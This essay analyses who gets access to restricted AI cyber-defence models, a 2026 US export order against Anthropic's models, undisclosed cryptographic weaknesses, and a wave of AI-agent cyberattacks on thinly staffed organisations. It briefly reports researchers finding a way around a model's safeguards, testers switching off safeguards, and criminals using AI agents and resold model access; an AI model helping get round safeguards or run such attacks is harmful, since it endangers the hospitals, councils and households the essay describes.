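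People in the absent regions still benefit from some of this work. When Samsung makes its phones safer, users in Lagos are safer too, and Anthropic points out that most of the new partners serve many countries besides their own. But no foreign vendor will scan software used in only one or two countries, such as a tax system that a local contractor might write for the Ghanaian government or a mobile-money service with 8 million customers. Someone local has to do it, and in June nobody in those countries appeared to have the model.

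Many institutions in rich countries also had to wait. The Japanese and Indian organisations on the Financial Times list joined about two months after the launch. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a small number of Indian organisations were included and that nobody has named them publicly. The telecoms group BT was the first British company admitted, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. The EU negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made Europe a rival offer. A second supplier gives a government an alternative if the first one refuses, but the next few weeks showed that this is less useful when both suppliers answer to the US government.

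### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was released to the general public, with safeguards that sent most cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The department acted after researchers at another company reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It did not publish the letter, so outsiders know its scope and reasons mostly second-hand, as Tech Policy Press pointed out.

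Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and had to comply at once. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

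| Date in 2026 | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | The public, worldwide |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations | None |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks about the rest | The public, worldwide |

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all these partners were American. The EU had lost the access it had just been offered.

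The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with an extra filter. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company was still working with the government on when its other domestic and foreign partners could have Mythos 5 back, so in practice the government still had a say over who got access next.

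Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the legal website Lawfare, describe the June order as the first American export control on an AI model itself. Earlier American controls applied to computer chips and, under a rule the Trump administration dropped in 2025, to the numerical weights that make up a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. One of its two legal grounds for the order was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered every foreigner. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

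India also put its own people first when it stopped vaccine exports in 2021, but doses were scarce. A French hospital that scans its software with Mythos 5 barely reduces an American hospital's access to the model, so the only good reason to exclude it is the danger that an attacker will get access to the model through it. That danger is real, but it depends on how well the hospital guards its accounts, and nationality is a poor guide to that. Read literally, the order barred a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital in Ohio but let an American criminal subscribe to Fable 5.

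Officials who believed that a dangerous capability was loose did not have weeks to assess each customer, and they could quickly write a letter restricting access by nationality. This might justify a blanket order for a few days, but it doesn't explain why the government included no allies on its first list when it began approving partners one by one.

### Reactions from allies and security professionals

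European politicians saw the shutdown as a warning about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls on AI, reports that President Macron said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off in that way. Some governments took the shutdown as a reason to build or buy their own alternatives.

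Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier, which told US national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depended. The government then required Anthropic to cut off allies who were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

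At a G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Such a scheme would have spared the allies from the June order, but Chatham House warned that it would also increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside the arrangement. A promise that existing partners will keep their access would do little for a country with no Glasswing partner. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) calls for a broader system of oversight that would end arbitrary and unilateral restrictions on advanced AI.

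American security professionals objected for a different reason. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that it had more than 40 signatories within two days, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and the security company Sophos. The number later passed 100. The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. The trade publication SC Media reported that they also considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that several other models, one of them Chinese and free to download, could do what had alarmed officials. Anthropic's own tests later supported the claim about other models.

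These two arguments conflict. If other models could do the same work as Fable 5, attackers gained little from it, but defenders also lost little when it became unavailable. Fable 5 already passed many cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, which remained available throughout. The loss was more serious for the Glasswing partners. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstrated flaw into a complete automated attack. That ability also helps defenders judge which flaws to repair first.

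The letter was right that the reported weakness did not justify cutting everyone off, though it probably overstated what ordinary defenders lost in less than three weeks. Some signatories also had an interest in the outcome, including a researcher at Nvidia, a Glasswing partner. The order did longer-lasting harm to foreign organisations' willingness to rely on the model, because a security team will hesitate to rebuild its work around a tool if an order sent on a Friday evening can end its access.

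### Access after the restoration

The order came ten days after a presidential executive order of 2 June had promised a more regular process. According to Compliance Week, the executive order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give them access to a new model for up to 30 days. Chatham House mentions reports that lobbying had cut this period from 90 days.

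In practice the government went beyond testing. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners approved by the government. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request and planned a broader one within weeks. A European customer who had switched to OpenAI to avoid an American order against Anthropic would have needed the same government's approval to use GPT-5.6 at launch. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A later article in Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models the public may have and which are only for approved users.

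Anthropic made several promises to the government when it brought Fable 5 back. It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for judging how serious such a weakness is. A shared scale could prevent another shutdown over a minor problem. Its proposed version scores four things:

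- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Anthropic is working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. These companies know the subject well, but they also sell AI or computing services, and a small hospital or a foreign government that lost access in June has no obvious way to take part. Anthropic has invited other companies in the industry to join.

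None of these arrangements rests on a law about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that without such a law the government can only regulate AI companies by stretching export controls and similar powers. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, a modest improvement that would need no new law. Companies and their foreign customers would then at least know in advance which models might be restricted.

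### Should the most widely used code come first?

Anthropic's rule gives priority to the most systemically important organizations. The alternative is to start with the worst defended, such as rural hospitals and small councils.

Suppose Anthropic has one place left in the programme. It could give the place to a software vendor with 50,000 customers, 10,000 of them low-capacity organisations, which lack the money or staff to run modern security. Each customer that installs the vendor's repairs for the flaws the model finds would lower its yearly chance of a serious break-in by 1 in 2,000. Assume that 70 per cent of the well-staffed customers install the repairs promptly, but only 20 per cent of the low-capacity ones. Anthropic could instead give the place to one badly defended hospital, which would cut the hospital's yearly chance of a break-in from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

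| Place goes to | Break-ins prevented each year | Of these, at low-capacity organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 15 | 1 |
| Hospital | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Giving the place to the vendor provides far more protection in total. It also provides more for low-capacity organisations, because even a poorly installed repair reaches 2,000 of them. On these numbers, someone who cared only about the worst defended would still choose the vendor. But low-capacity organisations get only a fifteenth of the protection, although they make up a fifth of the customers.

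The result depends on what the vendor would have done without the model. Google already had an AI system, Big Sleep, which found its first real flaw in late 2024. If a vendor's own tools would have caught 95 per cent of the flaws anyway, giving it the place prevents only 0.75 break-ins a year, 0.05 of them at low-capacity organisations. The hospital, at 0.1, is then the better choice for anyone who prioritises the worst defended. The richest technology companies, which filled much of the April list, are the most likely to be in this position. Their code is the most widely used, so even a small improvement to it may matter a great deal, but the 100-million-people test does not measure whether a company needed the help.

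Both rules support helping the maintainers of open-source software. A few volunteers with no security team or budget may maintain a program that runs inside thousands of products. Helping them protects a great many users and supports people who could not have done the work alone. Anthropic says that future expansions will give priority to maintainers of critical open-source code, and it has discussed with outside groups how to increase the capacity for reviewing and patching that code. Paying for this work may matter more than offering the model. A maintainer who receives 300 machine-written reports of flaws and no money to deal with them could end up worse off.

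The hospital example was also generous, because most hospitals buy their software and write little of their own, so a model that reads code has less to work on there. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords, exposed services and systems that hadn't been updated. A technician with a few free hours can change a default password without Mythos 5. This strengthens the case for giving the worst-defended organisations money and staff first, but weakens the case for giving them the model first, so a programme that offers only the model will always have good reasons to choose others.

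#### Would a wider release be safer?

Another answer to unequal access is to give everyone the model. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individual developers will eventually need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. Its roughly 200 partners in June were at most 0.2 per cent of that number.

A published model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. An attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find it, confirm it, repair it and get the repair installed. If both start together, the attacker will often finish first, so it makes sense to give defenders a head start, provided they use it to repair things that other people depend on.

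The head start is also short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Evidence from July suggests that freely available models had not yet caught up. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average. On a simulated company network it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the testers did. But one success in ten is already worrying if each attempt is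 cheap.

When the head start ends, the organisations that were left out will get a powerful model at the same time as their attackers, and most will be slower to use it. Glasswing's value to them depends almost entirely on what shared software the partners have repaired by then. Anthropic could reasonably make such repairs a condition of access, since a partner that used the model only on its own private systems would benefit without helping anyone else.

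Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) opposes any reliance on restricting access, though it accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of this kind. The think tank argues that restriction draws attention and money away from patching and stronger infrastructure, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's work for 2027. The cut looks unwise when attacks are getting cheaper, but nothing suggests that keeping the model from the public caused it, and a wider release would not have restored the budget. Stimson is more convincing on power. Each restricted release lets a few companies and officials decide who may defend themselves with the best tools, and they may get used to making that decision.

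#### Unpublished criteria and the advantage to incumbents

Early access can also be a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products. A smaller competitor without Mythos Preview could not test its software as thoroughly, or learn as early how to fit such a model into its services. Customers might sensibly prefer the company with access, and the added customers would make that company look more important when Anthropic next chooses partners. Anthropic may not have intended this, but choosing partners by the reach of their code will favour large firms.

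Better criteria would not remove that advantage, but publishing them would let outsiders see whether a smaller firm had a fair chance. Anthropic has given its general reason and the 100-million-people estimate, but an organisation that reads them still can't tell what security standard it must meet, how the company weighs a national health service against a software vendor, or why one country has partners and its neighbour has none. There is a decent argument for keeping partners' names secret, because a list would show attackers which accounts are worth stealing, but it doesn't apply to the selection rules. Anthropic asked the government for a transparent, fair and clear process, and others could ask Anthropic for the same.

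The government's list was even harder to assess than the company's. In April and June the company had a theory of whom to protect, although outsiders could not check how the company applied it. On 26 June the public learned that the organisations on the government's list were American and operated and defended critical infrastructure. In principle, someone might prefer a government to a company as the allocator because voters can remove it, but the order was aimed at foreign users, who cannot vote in American elections.

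The programme could be made fairer without growing much. Anthropic could reserve some places for partners whose code matters to one poorer country, and give each of them engineers along with the model. It could also tell organisations why it refused them and let them appeal, since appeals overturned some refusals of flood aid in Houston. Anthropic has plans that might help, including a verification programme that would open Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks. Whether it helps will depend on who can pass the verification, which could be as hard for a village clinic as customer checks are for a new laboratory ordering DNA.

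### Weaknesses in cryptography

By December 2026 the companies were restricting access to research findings that were more sensitive than a model. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

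These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so every program that uses the affected methods has them, however carefully it was written. A vendor can often repair an ordinary software flaw in days, but the remedy here is to replace the methods, which usually takes a large organisation years. The replacements already exist. They are called post-quantum cryptography, and standard-setters chose them because they should withstand attack by quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics, and the companies say that the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for them.

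That delay makes secrecy easier to defend here than with Mythos. If the companies published the details now, attackers could use them long before most defenders had switched to the new standards. Keeping the method secret doesn't stop anyone from protecting themselves, because those standards are public and free to use. A bank in Nairobi can follow them without permission from Anthropic or the US government.

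An organisation may still have trouble deciding what to replace first if it doesn't know which methods are weak, and how weak. The statement mentions sharing the findings only with the US government. An allied government or a foreign bank that doesn't know the details has to guess, or treat all of its older cryptography as equally urgent. Large organisations can afford to replace everything quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027, with their most critical systems sooner. A small utility will probably wait for its suppliers to do the work, and some of its equipment may be too old to accept the new methods.

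Encryption also needs both ends of a connection to use the same method. If a bank has upgraded its servers but a customer's old phone doesn't support the new cryptography, the bank must either refuse the connection or fall back on the weaker method. Each connection therefore has weakest-link protection, and companies that finish upgrading early will be safe only when they communicate with others that have finished too. This gives them a selfish reason to help their slower customers and suppliers.

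Nobody knows how long the findings will stay secret. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners by classing it as a munition, but the controls failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. Two companies reached the current findings independently within a few months, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. Another laboratory could find the same weaknesses and tell no one. The companies could give allied and poorer governments a confidential ranking of what to replace first, which could reduce the disadvantage of defenders abroad without revealing an attack. The ranking would be more likely to leak as more people received it, but even a short list would help a country with only a few specialists.

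## The autumn 2026 cyberattacks and organisations that could not defend themselves

In the autumn of 2026, criminals and spies used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, to break into companies and public bodies across the rich world. Most didn't need a restricted model or a secret flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. If so, an attack's success probably depended more on the victim's staff and budget than on the attacker's skill.

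The attackers' tools were cheap. Many combined free software, originally written for security testers, with an open-weight model or illegally resold access to a commercial one. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such program, Artex. CrowdStrike, an American security company, traced an eleven-day campaign that used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). A human operator oversaw AI agents working on several targets at once. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers at nine of the organisations.

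### Counting the attacks

Official figures are patchy. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring daily rate, and AI probably played a part in many of the breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

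Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms for *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), carried in Claims Journal. Most described large increases in October, often between 30 and 100 per cent.

| Firm | Incidents or attacks in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on October 2025 |
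| LevelBlue | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on October 2025, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Flat on October 2025 |

Sophos and Huntress have many small and medium-sized customers, but their flat counts don't show that smaller organisations escaped the wave, because those customers pay someone to watch their networks and the most vulnerable organisations often don't. All the firms' figures come from clients and callers, so they leave out a clinic that never noticed a break-in, and a company that rang five firms for help could appear in several firms' counts of calls. The figures also don't show how much of the extra work was due to AI. Google's 2026 review of the previous year's investigations, which EconoTimes cites, found that human mistakes and organisational weaknesses were still behind most successful intrusions.

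Large organisations were among the victims. Thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, and attackers got into the European Commission. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and the Canadian government's digital infrastructure were also hit.

News coverage of the autumn attacks doesn't show whether size offered protection, because small victims mostly don't make the news. Surveys are also skewed towards large firms, which attract more attacks but also employ people who notice them. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 74 per cent of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43 per cent of all businesses. Determining whether wealth protected organisations would require data on what each attack cost the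 victim relative to its budget and how long the victim took to recover, and none of the autumn's counts includes either.

### Whom the response firms turned away

After a serious break-in, most organisations call an incident-response firm, whose specialists find out how the attackers got in, remove them and help to restore the systems. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia ran out of specialists. It turned away a cryptocurrency company, several European companies and an American company facing a ransom demand. Guy Segal, its chief executive, told Reuters that the firm had rejected as many victims that day as in the first six months of the year. The American company tried to pay the ransom, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

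Le Fil IA's *Submergées par les cyberattaques, les pontes de la cybersécurité refusent des clients* (2026), a French summary of NBC News reporting, quotes Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as saying that responders were declining most of the companies that approached them. Carmakal compared the situation to calling the fire brigade about a burning house, hearing that nobody can come, and getting the same answer from the next station. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes Greg Davison, who spent a weekend taking calls from hacked companies and found that the response firms he rang for help were fully booked too.

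The shortage was partly due to harder cases. At Palo Alto Networks, investigations that one consultant could once handle now needed teams of five to 20, according to Sabin (2026) in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*. A firm with 100 investigators could therefore run only five to 20 such cases at once, down from 100. Palo Alto moved staff from other projects, but its subcontractors were also fully booked.

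When specialists were scarce, insurance seems to have mattered less than a retainer, which is a contract signed with a response firm before anything goes wrong. EconoTimes reports that, according to the insurance broker Marsh, clients with retainers may get priority, while an insurer's list of approved responders does not reserve any firm's capacity. Everyone else gets help if the firm has people to spare. A small company with a cyber policy might therefore have been insured for the cost of a specialist but unable to get one.

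CrowdStrike also says that prepared clients come first, but it sells retainers, so it has an interest in saying so. Marsh's account is more persuasive because a broker has little reason to play down what a policy provides. Sygnia's refusals also fit Marsh's account, since the firm had no room for new business. But Reuters doesn't say how big the rejected companies were or whether any had insurance, so there is no direct evidence that they were poorer than the clients Sygnia kept.

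A response firm can reasonably put its existing paying clients first, but the result resembles the vaccine queue of 2021, when buyers who could pay before the emergency had reserved the early doses.

### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, then an industry analyst, introduced the term "security poverty line" in 2011 for the point below which an organisation can't protect itself effectively. Besides money, an organisation needs expertise to know what to fix, the practical capability to fix it, and enough influence to make suppliers cooperate. A hospital technician may know that a scanner runs dangerously old software but be unable to update it without the manufacturer's approval. The manufacturer will probably listen to a national hospital chain that threatens to buy its scanners elsewhere, but it can safely ignore a clinic with one scanner.

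Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether an organisation is above Nather's line. A ten-person law firm that rents well-managed software may be above it, while a government department with thousands of staff and thirty-year-old systems may be below it.

Organisations well above the line can spend too much on cybersecurity. After attacks on Marks & Spencer and other British retailers in 2025, the industry spent freely. "Cost didn't seem to be an issue," the insurance director of the retail group Kingfisher recalled in Hinton (2026), *Most UK Retailers Hit By Cyber Disruption Say They Overspend On Cyber*. Marsh surveyed 350 retail executives in April and May 2026. Of those whose companies had been through a major cyber disruption, 64 per cent thought they were now spending too much for poor returns, and 14 per cent thought they were underinvesting. The executives may have judged differently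 after the October attacks.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to attack. That criticism is fair for a profitable firm that delayed replacing its servers to pay a larger dividend, but not for a council that delayed the same work to keep its care homes open.

### Why small targets became worth attacking

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They argue that neglecting security was sometimes a rational gamble for these organisations because attackers had little to gain from them, but that AI makes the gamble riskier.

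An attacker who wants money will attack when

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what a successful attack brings in, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a charity could pay a ransom of £20,000 and an attack would succeed one time in ten. The expected gain is £2,000. If the attempt takes two weeks of a skilled criminal's time, worth £5,000, he will leave the charity alone. If an agent can make the attempt for £50 of computing, he will attack the charity and thousands of others like it.

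The figures in that example are invented, but real attack costs have also fallen. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), an Estonian defence doctrine, estimates that one more attempt took months of expert work in 2018 and hours of computing in 2026. Poor organisations lose the most from this, because a low V was much of their protection.

Murphy and Stone also worry about speed. The average time attackers took to exploit a newly published flaw fell from about two months in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to figures Raieste and colleagues cite. A trailing-edge organisation that worked hard for three years to match today's best defenders could still be too slow by then.

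AI can also make defence cheaper, for example by finding flaws before attackers do. The NCSC notes that current attack programs are noisy and therefore easy to detect. But an attack at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may still go unnoticed at an organisation whose technician works only on weekdays. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

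### How slow repairs concentrate the damage

A software flaw can put thinly staffed organisations at greater risk than well-staffed ones, even after a fix is available. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations use the same flawed program, and half are well staffed and half thinly staffed. Within a month of the maker publishing a fix, 90 per cent of the well-staffed organisations install it, but only 30 per cent of the thinly staffed ones do. That leaves 400 organisations exposed, 350 of them thinly staffed.

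Suppose attackers arrive after five days, when 40 per cent of the well-staffed users and 5 per cent of the others have installed the repair.

| Attack begins | Well-staffed users exposed | Thinly staffed users exposed | Thinly staffed share of all exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a month | 50 | 350 | 88% |
| After five days | 300 | 475 | 61% |

Faster attacks endanger more users, both well staffed and thinly staffed, but the number of exposed well-staffed users grows sixfold. This may help explain why so many capable organisations were among the autumn's victims. Well-staffed organisations can make up a growing share of victims even while thinly staffed ones remain much more likely to suffer an attack.

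In this example, extra help would do the most good among thinly staffed users. Raising the share of them who patch within the month from 30 to 60 per cent would protect 150 more users, while getting all 500 well-staffed users to patch in that time would protect only 50 more. The same limit applies to repairs made under Project Glasswing.

On 1 December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. The advice is sound, but an organisation that needs a month to install a patch can't follow it without more staff or software that updates itself.

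### Hospitals, water utilities, councils and small firms

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 35 per cent of small organisations said their cyber resilience was inadequate, seven times the share in 2022, while the share of large organisations saying so nearly halved. In the public sector, 38 per cent said their resilience was inadequate, compared with 10 per cent of medium and large private companies. These are executives' opinions of their own organisations, and small firms may have become more worried without becoming less secure. But if worry alone explained the change, large firms would probably have become more worried too. In October 2026, Akshay Joshi, who runs the Forum's cybersecurity centre, was still describing a widening gap in *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026).

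McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 elderly and disabled patients on the public Medicare programme from 2016 to 2021. The attacks delayed care for people who were already in hospital. In 2025 Microsoft estimated that basic security improvements would cost $30,000 to $40,000 for each independent rural hospital in the United States. A large hospital might spend that on a single contractor, but many rural hospitals lose money every year.

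Most American water utilities are small, and many have no security specialist. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic legal requirements on security and emergency planning. Some had never changed default passwords. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer programme that grew out of a hacker conference, plans to pay security companies to protect rural systems. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) reports that the programme is seeking charitable grants for this, and that its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in. He is probably right, because utilities will still need someone watching their networks every night after the grants run out.

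Residents pay when their council can't defend itself against a cyberattack. A ransomware attack in 2020 cost Redcar and Cleveland, a council in north-east England, about £10 million. Central government gave it £3.7 million, and the council had to cover most of the rest from its reserves and money for local services.

Small firms can also lose heavily when another organisation is attacked. When attackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 British organisations. Many were suppliers and dealers whose own computers kept working. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the carmaker, hoping the money would reach its suppliers. A record of attacks by victim size would list this one under large firms, although it also hurt many small ones.

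### Households and AI-assisted fraud

Households have no security staff. AI lets a fraudster write fluent, personal messages to thousands of people and imitate a relative's voice from a short recording. Zorz reports that 73 per cent of respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey said cyber-enabled fraud had affected them or someone in their network in 2025. This figure doesn't measure the share of households that lost money, because the Forum surveys mainly executives and experts, and a "network" can be large. It also doesn't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't.

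Whether a victim gets the money back depends on the country, and on whether she made the payment herself.

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A thief broke into the account and took money | The bank must usually refund most of it if the customer reports it quickly | The bank must usually refund it |
| A fraudster tricked the customer into sending money to another domestic account | The bank generally owes nothing under federal law | Banks must usually refund up to £85,000 |
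| The customer was tricked into sending money abroad | The bank generally owes nothing | Outside the mandatory scheme |

British banks have had to refund most victims of such tricks since October 2024. The victim's bank and the fraudster's bank split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rules also cover very small businesses and small charities. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, and can keep the first £100 of a claim, unless a vulnerability affected the victim's ability to protect herself. The £100 deduction makes little difference to someone who lost a house deposit, but it leaves someone who lost £90 of grocery money with no refund.

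The British scheme works like compulsory insurance, except that customers presumably pay for it through slightly worse terms on their accounts instead of buying a policy. It could make some people less careful, which is the usual argument for the deduction and the negligence rule. In the United States, the same scam call can cost a pensioner her savings. Americans over 60 reported losing nearly $5 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. Older people often have more savings to steal, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and wealth in such figures.

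### Does the damage follow class?

Grace Blakeley, a British socialist writer, made the class argument in a December 2026 essay, and it has considerable merit. Companies with money can pay for retainers, staff and newer systems. People who rely on public hospitals, councils and state benefits can't buy better security for those services, however careful they are. The World Bank's work on disasters also shows that a given loss does more harm to a poor household than to a richer one.

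The victims included large organisations such as Binance and the European Commission, but an organisation's size is a poor guide to the wealth of the people who depend on it. The Department for Work and Pensions, which took systems offline after the attack, is one of Britain's largest public bodies and pays benefits to some of the country's poorest people. A week's delay in a payment would inconvenience a well-off pensioner but could cause someone on unemployment benefit to miss their rent.

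Class explains who recovers from an attack better than it explains who gets attacked. Savings, insurance and influence all help with recovery, but rich people with large savings are attractive targets for fraud, and cryptocurrency companies attract thieves because they hold money that is easy to move. The effect of class in the autumn of 2026 remains partly untested, because nobody has published losses by household income or by the wealth of each organisation's users.

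### Raising the minimum standard

Estonia has faced heavy cyberattacks from a much larger opponent since 2007. Raieste and colleagues, who include government officials, bankers and employees of the technology company Nortal, propose six policies based on that experience. One is to "raise the floor" by setting a minimum standard for every regulated organisation, with stricter rules for systems the country can't do without. A regulator could suspend an unsafe service or force it to switch to a fallback. This would raise the cost of the easiest attacks (c in the attacker's calculation).

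A minimum standard protects customers who can't judge a company's security for themselves. But it doesn't give organisations the means to comply, and a rural hospital that fails an inspection can't close while it looks for $40,000. Small shops and charities may also fall outside the rules. A standard for public services would need a grant attached, or it would mainly punish organisations that can't afford adequate security.

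Two other parts of the doctrine could help poorer organisations more directly. Raieste and colleagues want the state to begin by naming the few functions whose loss would endanger life, public order or the financial system, and to rehearse a fallback for each. That protects everyone who needs those functions, whichever organisation runs them. They also propose training reservists, students and citizens to help the professionals, much as the Nordic countries plan for war. In October 2026 such a reserve could have taken on some of the simpler cases that commercial firms were refusing.

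#### Sharing the staff

Small organisations that can't employ a whole security team can share one. Having one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five full-time employees before allowing for holidays. Fifty small councils could share a team of ten, and if each employee cost £70,000 a year, each council would pay £14,000 a year.

In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center gave states, towns and schools free warnings and security services. Federal funding ended in September 2025, a year before the attacks surged, and the centre began charging for membership. The towns that can't afford the fee are likely to be the ones that needed the service most.

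#### Making suppliers responsible

If a flaw in one program exposes 1,000 users, it is usually cheaper for the maker to prevent it than for each user to repair it. Vendor liability puts the cost on the maker. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, property damage and lost personal data caused by a defect, including a failure to supply security updates. Only individuals can claim, so a patient harmed by a defect may have a better legal position than the hospital, which still needs a contract that makes its supplier pay.

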